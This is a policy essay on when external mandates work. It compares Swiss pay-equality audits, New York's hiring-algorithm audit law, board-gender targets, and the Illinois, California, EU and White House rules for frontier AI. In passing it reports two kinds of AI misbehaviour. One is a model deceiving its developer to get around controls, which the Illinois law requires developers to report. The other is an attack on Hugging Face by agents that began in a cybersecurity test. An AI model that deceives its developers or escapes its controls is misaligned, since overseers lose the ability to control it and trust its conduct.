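Switzerland also tried a voluntary approach first. According to 1815.ch's *Ständeratskommission schwächt Massnahmen zur Lohngleichheit ab*, the government concluded that its voluntary "equal pay dialogue" had not achieved its goal. The law that followed has applied since July 2020 to employers with at least 100 staff. Bundesamt für Justiz's *Zwischenbilanz der Umsetzung der Artikel 13a bis 13i des Gleichstellungsgesetzes (GlG)* (2025), the justice office's official interim report, sets out three duties:

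1. Analyse the organisation's pay for differences between women and men, and repeat the analysis every four years.
2. Have an independent body check the analysis within a year.
3. Tell employees the result in writing within a year of the check.

Employers can have the check done by a licensed audit firm, an outside organisation that works for equality or represents employees, or their own staff's representatives. Most choose an audit firm. The check is formal, so the auditor confirms that the employer did the analysis properly but doesn't redo it.

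The law provides for no government inspections or penalties. An employer whose first analysis shows equal pay never has to do another. It could pass in 2021, start paying women less in 2022, and not have to check again before the law expires in July 2032.

Lanfranconi, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Zwischenbilanz zum Vollzug von Art. 13a-13i GlG*, the study behind the official report, wrote to all 6,028 employers covered by the law. The 2,404 that replied described their own compliance:

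| Duty | Met it | Did not | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse pay | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Have the analysis checked | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Tell employees | 49% | 19% | 33% |
| All three | About 45% | Just under a third | About a quarter |

The government provides a free tool for the analysis, and most employers needed one to three days to complete it. Just over half of the reasons employers gave for skipping it were that they already paid equally, but they can't have known this without some kind of analysis. Under the law, public employers are meant to be a model for others, and all of them must publish something about their analysis. Only half of those that replied had done so.

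The results also depend on who reports them. Of the employers surveyed, 1.2% said that their analysis had shown a gap above the tolerance threshold, while auditors put the share at 3.4%. About 75% of employers reported no difference at all between the sexes, compared with the auditors' estimate of 69%. Experts told the researchers that some companies had made adjustments and rerun the analysis. These companies may have raised women's pay, which was the purpose of the law, or they may only have changed the data.

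Both sides in the Swiss debate have overstated what the survey found. Swissinfo's *Swiss companies failing to observe equal pay obligations* reports that more than half of companies have not met their obligations, but that count includes employers that left questions blank, some of which may have complied. Schweizerischer Gewerbeverband (2025), the small business association, replies that over 80% of companies that answered had done the analysis, and objects to treating the rest as suspects. Its figure covers only the analysis, which is the first duty.

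Of all 6,028 employers, about 18% said they had met every duty and about 13% admitted breaking at least one. Nobody knows whether the other 69% complied. The researchers telephoned 15 employers that hadn't replied and found that 12 had done an analysis, almost the same rate as among those that had replied. But 15 is too few to be conclusive, and employers that break the law are presumably less willing to talk about it. Lanfranconi and colleagues think the true rate of full compliance is probably below 45%.

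The British government could check its own website to see which employers had complied, without needing a survey. This is a large part of the difference between the two laws, along with the fines. The British law covers only larger employers, and larger employers in Switzerland complied more often than smaller ones, so the compliance gap between the two countries would probably be smaller if their laws covered the same kinds of employer.

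The Swiss government now plans to report by the end of 2027, two years earlier than it first intended, on whether the law has affected pay. In June 2026 the upper house of parliament voted to let the law expire in 2032 as scheduled, according to blue News (2026).

### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

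The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 28 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. The impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that the tool may be unfair and warrants investigation.

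The four-fifths rule can disagree with the two-standard-deviation test that analysts used on federal contractors' hiring. Selection rates of 28 and 40 in 100 give a ratio of 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is only about 1.8 standard deviations, which passes the statistical test. If the tool selected 3,800 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio would pass at 0.95, but the gap would fail at 2.9 standard deviations. An employer that could choose its test after seeing the numbers could often find one it passed.

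Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and that employers would be embarrassed into choosing better ones.

### Why silence is ambiguous

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as if they were applying for jobs and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Their searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

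These numbers look terrible, but we can't tell from them how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether they use a tool this way. If two employers use identical software and only one says it gives the score the most weight, the law covers only that one.

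An employer that publishes nothing may therefore have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may have an audit that it doesn't want anyone to see. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that should. If 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, 18 audit reports would mean 90% compliance, but if 200 did, the same 18 would mean 9%. Of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

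The published audits were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.80. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools, perhaps most, score below 0.80. Some of these people had clients who paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

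An employer can have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. The highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.70 could be used as evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Employers also had little reason to expect a fine, because the city acts on complaints and few applicants know when software has screened them out.

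In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by a technology company, gives the main counts:

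- The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17.
- The city had received two complaints in two years.
- When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain, only three reached the right place.

The test calls suggest that people who tried to complain often couldn't, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to most of the recommendations. But better complaint handling won't solve the underlying problem, which is that the city doesn't know who uses the software. It could find out by, for example, requiring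 every employer that buys the software to register the purchase and explain why the law does or doesn't apply.

### When voluntary targets worked

The strongest evidence for voluntary action comes from the boards of British companies. In 2011, the year Think, Act, Report began, a government-commissioned review asked the companies in the FTSE 100, the largest on the London stock market, to double women's share of their board seats. They did so by 2015, and companies later met higher targets of 33% and 40%. Norway also tried a voluntary phase, but it failed and a quota followed.

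| Voluntary scheme | What it asked for | Time allowed | What stood behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, Act, Report, 2011 | Progress on equal pay, published by the employer | No deadline | A reserve power to make employers publish | Four companies had published by August 2014 |
| British boards, 2011 | 25% women, up from 12.5% | Four years | Annual public counts, and the threat of a quota from London or Brussels | About 26% |
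| Norwegian boards, 2003 | 40% of each sex, when women held under 10% of seats | About 18 months | A quota that parliament had already passed | Missed, so the quota took effect in 2006 |

All three schemes had the threat of compulsion behind them, so the threat alone can't explain why one succeeded. The British board target had a number and a date, and companies already had to publish the names of their directors, so journalists and campaigners could count the women themselves. A company that signed up to Think, Act, Report and then published nothing looked much like one that was still working on it.

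The Norwegian target was also far harder to reach. British companies had to add about 12 percentage points in four years, while Norwegian ones had to add 30 in a year and a half. Britain's success and Norway's failure therefore don't show that Norwegian companies were less willing, or that a voluntary target could have achieved what Norway's quota did.

Once the Norwegian quota took effect, existing companies had two years to comply, and a court could dissolve those that didn't. Women held about 40% of board seats by 2008. Their share had grown roughly twice as fast per year since the law passed as it did on the British boards. But the quota applied only to public limited companies, and many companies changed their legal form around that time. Some probably did so to escape the quota, much as a New York employer can escape the audit by changing how it describes its use of software.

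May's warning that compulsion produces the bare minimum applies to voluntary targets too. The 2015 target counted all board seats equally, and British companies met it mostly by appointing women to the seats that were easiest to fill, those of non-executive directors, who oversee a company part-time. Fewer than one in ten executive directors, who run the companies, were women.

### The European Union's joint pay assessments

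The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, is meant to ensure that pay gaps are corrected as well as reported. Employers with at least 100 staff will have to report the pay gap for each group of employees who do the same work or work of equal value. This avoids the problem with the British figures, in which a gap may reflect only who holds the senior jobs.

An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with its workers' representatives if the average pay gap in some group is at least 5%, the employer can't justify the gap on objective, gender-neutral grounds, and it hasn't corrected the gap within six months of reporting it. The two sides must then examine the causes and agree on measures to remove them. The results go to the staff and a public monitoring body.

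The directive leaves employers some of the discretion that weakened other schemes. They can offer a justification for any gap and may have some say in how workers are grouped. Narrower groups can make a disparity harder to see, as with the federal contractors. But workers' representatives take part in the assessment, so someone other than management will see the evidence.

The joint assessments have barely started because governments have been slow to pass the laws needed to require them. A directive binds governments, and private employers generally have no duty under it until their country passes a law. All 27 member states were supposed to do so by 7 June 2026. According to Simpson and Dian-Hansell, in *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It*, four did (Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta). Three others had partly done so, ten had published a draft, and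 ten, including Germany and Spain, had not published one.

*Gender Pay Transparency Directive* (Davies, 2026) reported that the number of countries with final legislation had risen to five by 27 July. The European Commission refused to extend the deadline and has signalled that it may take countries to court. Sweden has said it might not adopt the directive at all (Mayer Brown, 2026).

Even in the countries that were on time, employers with at least 150 staff do not have to submit their first pay reports under the directive until June 2027. They then have six months to correct an unexplained gap, so the first compulsory joint assessments are unlikely before the end of that year.

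## When an external mandate is needed

Britain's pay gap law got thousands of employers to publish figures that few had published voluntarily. But some of those employers presumably had little to correct, and they still have to do the calculation every year. Any legal duty also applies to organisations that would have behaved well without it, so a government needs a way to judge when the duty is worth the burden.

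### Private gain and public gain

An organisation will fix a fault on its own if it knows about the fault and expects to gain more from the repair than it spends. The public should want the repair if everyone's combined gains exceed the cost. A mandate can therefore help when the repair costs more than the organisation would gain but less than everyone would gain in total.

A hypothetical company could spend $3 million to repair a fault that has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion disaster. The company would bear $100 million of the damage through lawsuits, damaged property and lost customers, so its expected gain from the repair is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. The expected gain for everyone, including the company, is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. The company leaves the fault alone because the repair would lose it $2 million on average, even though the repair's total benefit is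 almost seven times its cost.

The answer changes with the cost of the repair:

| Cost of repair | Does the company gain? | Does the public gain? | What a mandate could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Yes | Yes | Make the company look for the fault |
| $3 million | No | Yes | Make the company fix it |
| $30 million | No | No | Waste money |

The case for the repair depends on the 1% estimate. If the true figure is 0.1%, the public gains only $2 million from the repair, and the company is right to leave the fault alone. The company usually makes this estimate, and it has a reason to prefer a lower number. Before the loss of *Challenger*, estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle differed by a factor of 1,000, and the lowest came from NASA's managers. A law that orders companies to make all "justified" repairs would achieve little if the companies decided what was justified.

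A mandate can cost more than the benefit it produces. Suppose a law requires 20 companies to have an audit costing $1 million each. Two of them have the $3 million fault, and an audit leads to a repair half the time. The law then produces one repair on average, with a net benefit of $17 million, but the audits cost $20 million. If the government could limit the law to the five riskiest companies, and these included both faulty ones, the audits would cost $5 million and the public would gain $12 million overall. The cost objection is therefore strongest against mandates that cover every company. Congress had a similar reason for exempting small companies from the requirement that an outside auditor attest to their financial controls.

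### Making the company pay for the harm

A government could instead change who pays for the disaster. If courts made the company bear half the harm, or $1 billion, it would gain $10 million from the repair and would act without an audit mandate. It would break even at a 15% share, or $300 million. Liability also leaves the decision to the people who know most about the fault, and costs nothing at companies that have no faults.

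But a company can't pay more than it has. If ours is worth $200 million, a $1 billion judgment costs it only $200 million, so its expected gain from the repair is $2 million and it doesn't make the repair. Victims also have to prove who harmed them. If they would succeed only a quarter of the time, then even if the company could pay in full, it would expect to pay $250 million of a $1 billion liability. Its expected gain from the repair would be $2.5 million, which is still too little. Both problems are serious for AI, because the worst disasters could cost more than any developer is worth, and it may be hard to prove that an attacker relied on a particular model.

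Some lawmakers have proposed reducing liability to encourage audits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an early version of California's SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if an approved private body had certified it. A company with immunity would have less reason to fix anything the certifier had missed. California has since enacted a different version of SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405. An audit can still help a company reduce its liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Reducing liability in exchange for audits is reasonable only if the auditors find most faults.

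### Visibility, reversibility and rivals

A company has more to lose from a fault that outsiders can see. Customers will avoid a restaurant with a dirty dining room, but they can't see the kitchen. A duty to publish may be enough if the fault is visible, or would be once the company published one reliable figure. If the fault is hidden, someone needs the right to go in and look, or employees need protection when they speak up.

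The timing of a check should depend partly on whether the harm can be reversed. A court can later order a company to refund customers it overcharged, but it cannot reverse a death. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) compares AI with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House adviser who worked on AI strategy, makes a good argument against holding AI models back in the same way. It argues that developers learn how to make safeguards work from large-scale public use, and that you can't "purely think your way to safety". This is convincing for reversible faults, such as a filter that blocks harmless questions, but much less so for a model that might help someone release a virus, because developers would learn of the fault only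 after the harm was done.

Competition can lead a company to leave a fault unrepaired even when it would bear much of the harm. Suppose our company would pay for half the disaster, so it gains $10 million from the repair. The repair itself costs $3 million, but it also delays the product by a month, which loses the company $9 million in profit to a competitor. The total cost is $12 million, so the company skips the repair. If a law requires every competitor to make the same repair, customers can't switch to one that skipped it, and the cost falls back towards $3 million. The public's calculation should mostly leave out the $9 million, because the competitor gains what the company loses.

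Delay is especially expensive for AI developers because, according to Hyperdimensional, they recover a significant share of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. This supports Anthropic's argument that a company that paused alone would hand the lead to less careful ones, and it is a reason for a mandate that binds all developers. But a national law may not bind foreign rivals, and a state law covers only companies that do business in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the limited reach of state law as a small problem for now. It argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because leading developers will operate in those states.

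### Choosing what to require

In their 2003 article "Management-Based Regulation", Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish three things a regulator can require. It can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter. It can set a performance standard, such as a limit on emissions, and let each factory decide how to meet it. Or it can require a company to find its own risks, plan how to control them and document what it does. Coglianese and Lazer call this third approach management-based regulation.

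Their choice between these depends mainly on whether the regulator can measure the result and whether the companies are alike:

| | Companies are alike | Companies differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator can measure the result** | Technology or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Regulator can't measure the result** | Technology standard | Management-based regulation |

Food safety is one example. Inspectors can't test every fish, and processing plants differ too much for one set of equipment rules. American regulators therefore require seafood processors to work out where contamination could occur, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records for inspectors to read.

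AI developers belong in the same cell of the table. Their models differ, and nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. A rule requiring a particular safeguard could also be out of date within months. Hyperdimensional warned in June 2026 that a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September.

The private-gain test implies that management-based regulation alone won't get companies to make repairs that aren't in their own interest. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. This should work for the $500,000 repair, which a company will want to make once it finds it, but a company that finds the $3 million repair will write it down and do nothing. Lori Bennear (2007) found that factories in states with such planning laws reduced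 their toxic releases by more than factories elsewhere. This suggests that planning does help companies find worthwhile repairs, although the factories reported those releases themselves.

It also makes box-ticking easy, because a regulator can check that a plan exists more easily than it can check whether anyone uses it. American employers, for example, adopted grievance procedures that judges accepted without asking whether they worked. The best protection is to check some results as well as the paperwork. A food inspector can test a few fish, and an AI regulator could have someone repeat a few of the developer's safety tests.

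### Penalties that rise

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) explains how a regulator can enforce rules without treating every company as a criminal. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base, where most cases should end, then rises through warnings, fines, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up if the company doesn't cooperate.

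The severe penalties at the top of the pyramid help persuasion work at the bottom. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants made the nuclear industry's own inspectors more persuasive. Intermediate penalties matter too, because a regulator that can only send letters or shut a company down will rarely shut one down over a moderate fault, and companies will know this.

The book also describes "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. The rules still draw on the company's inside knowledge, but the company is no longer free to ignore them. The regulator's approval is essential, because otherwise the company could write rules so lax that it could hardly break them.

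In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly, which risks capture, where the regulator comes to serve the industry. They propose giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiations, so that a lenient regulator can't secretly make a deal with the company. This would be difficult for AI because some of the information could help an attacker, but a few vetted groups could see it under the same conditions as an auditor.

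### What the AI laws compel

The main laws on advanced AI come close to enforced self-regulation. Developers write safety frameworks, and the law makes them follow what they wrote. Here they are beside the voluntary White House Accord:

| Instrument | What it compels | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents | No routine outside check; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
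| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | A state office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus an independent audit every year | An auditor the developer chooses and pays | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors must register; developers need not have an audit | The state oversees auditors | None for a developer without an audit |
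| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing | An auditor the company chooses | None |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to verification. Under the California and New York laws, developers report on themselves, although their reports must cover any use of outside evaluators.

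The EU relies on a code of practice to fill in the details of its AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework. For the riskiest models, they also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The EU can therefore use more of the enforcement pyramid than the American states can.

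### The audit in Illinois

Illinois's law passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its audit requirement applies only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

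The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer still sets the thresholds for dangerous abilities and decides what to do when a model reaches one. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The auditor would then check the developer against the new version, so Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause under this law.

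Some of the rules protect the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. Illinois could have required a state agency to assign the auditors.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. The law gives state officials access only to the redacted copy. To judge whether the redactions were justified, they would have to get the full text another way, such as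 through a lawsuit.

The law also helps expose hidden faults by protecting employees who work on serious safety risks. They can report a problem when they see it instead of waiting for the annual audit. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, update them every month on the investigation and pass the concerns to directors every quarter.

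The law requires developers to report only certain incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers have 72 hours to report harm of that kind. They must also report a theft of model weights or a loss of control if either injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

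As far as the public knows, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if it counted as deception of the developer. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI might claim it because the attack began in a cybersecurity test. A prosecutor could answer that the test was designed to elicit hacking, not to get the agents to deceive OpenAI. A company deciding what to report within 72 hours could easily interpret such uncertainties in its own favour.

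### Whether the fines are large enough

The private-gain test can also show whether a fine is likely to change a company's behaviour. If the framework of the company with the $3 million repair requires that repair, the company breaks the law by skipping it. The company gains only $1 million from the repair, so the expected fine has to be at least $2 million to make up the difference.

| Highest fine | Chance of a fine needed for the company to act |
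|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in Illinois) | Even certainty isn't enough |
| $3 million (later violations in Illinois) | 67% |
| $600 million (EU, for a company with $20 billion in turnover) | 0.33% |

In Illinois, a company with only $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.6% of it for a later violation. That figure understates the pressure on companies, because a court might count several violations, a published audit could embarrass the company, and victims might use the findings in their own lawsuits. But courts seldom impose the maximum. The state's fines are best suited to duties that cost little to meet, such as filing a report, and look too small to make a company delay an important model.

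Illinois's audit penalties cannot apply before 2028. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the $2,500 he seeks per violation is far below SB 53's maximum.

### Who pays and who gets left out

Large companies can spread the cost of an audit over more sales. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 4% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. A universal mandate could therefore protect established developers from new competitors, which is one reason to be wary when they ask for regulation. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. OpenAI may have wanted a rule that made caution less costly for everyone, or one that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet, and the two motives are hard to tell apart.

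Illinois's revenue threshold deals with much of this problem, but it exempts small companies from audits even if their models are very dangerous. They still have to publish basic information about those models. The computing threshold will also become less useful if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. From 2029 the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report, which can recommend changes to the law. This should help, provided the agency has people who can tell when the threshold has stopped working. Large developers pay fees to cover the cost of running the system, so the agency at least has a source of money to hire such people.

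### Registering the auditors in California

California chose to regulate auditors before requiring anyone to use them. From January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. According to Mondaq, auditors may not check their own earlier work, accept work if an outside interest could impair their objectivity, or staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the client in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

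SB 813 adds a higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with government credentials. The office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Neither law requires AI developers to be audited, though the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives a different impression. California does require independent audits in one narrower area. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 1119 imposes child-safety audits on operators of companion chatbots.

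Regulating auditors first is sensible if a mandate follows. If Illinois had demanded audits immediately, developers would have had to choose from very few experienced auditors, with no agreed way to tell good ones from bad. But without a mandate, the developers that most need an audit can decline one. On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. In the order, he also considers placing verification organisations inside leading AI companies.

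### Federal review before release

The federal government came closer than any state to requiring approval of AI models, but without a published standard. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft allowed 90 days for the review and the signed order 30. One consultant it cites attributes a delay in signing to industry objections. That could be a sign of capture, but 90 days is also a large part of a model's most profitable period.

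According to Hyperdimensional, the review soon became a licensing system in practice. The administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Hyperdimensional argues that officials didn't know what a developer would have to do to satisfy them, so it was always safest to refuse. The essay includes a disclaimer that it isn't OpenAI's view, which suggests some connection to the company, and developers have an interest in faster releases. The complaint is still fair, because companies can't tell how to comply when there is no written standard.

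He also doubted that the government could write a good one soon, because he knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Officials had hired someone with that experience to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, but dismissed him within days. Hatheway points to a longer-term cause: nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for salaries that universities can't match. She would fund independent research institutes with their own computing power to test models before and after release.

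The case for having outside auditors do the technical work is stronger when the regulator is weak. But a weak regulator also has trouble noticing when auditors are lenient, so the government still has to hire some experts of its own.

Secrecy puts companies that were not consulted at a further disadvantage. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies about the rules for advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government had not published the result. Unlike a large developer, a start-up may not know which official to ask what the rules mean.

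### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and public use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems.
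3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord goes further than the Illinois law in one respect, by calling for a board committee. Internal audit was almost absent from the frameworks companies had published by the end of 2025, so the Accord's second and fourth layers could fill a gap. They also address correction directly, whereas most disclosure laws leave it to public pressure.

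But the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. It sets no qualifications for auditors, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. A company could receive a damning report, fix nothing and tell the public that its audit was complete.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a more favourable view, arguing that a flexible commitment can keep up with the technology and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public promise. That threat would give the Accord some force, but a promise of "robust" controls is hard to prove false. Cato itself asks who would decide what counts as robust, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. It also notes that a new developer could decline to sign, and that smaller companies had no say in a standard that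 courts might later apply to them.

The Accord says that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". No federal law required such audits when the companies signed it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Cato says some proposals in Congress are similar to the Accord. A separate federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

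The Accord at first had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some when they met administration officials on 3 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day. Britain's voluntary target for women on company boards also had a deadline, but anyone could check progress by counting the directors. Under the Accord, outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor, but not what the auditor found. The auditors may also start work a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to assess.
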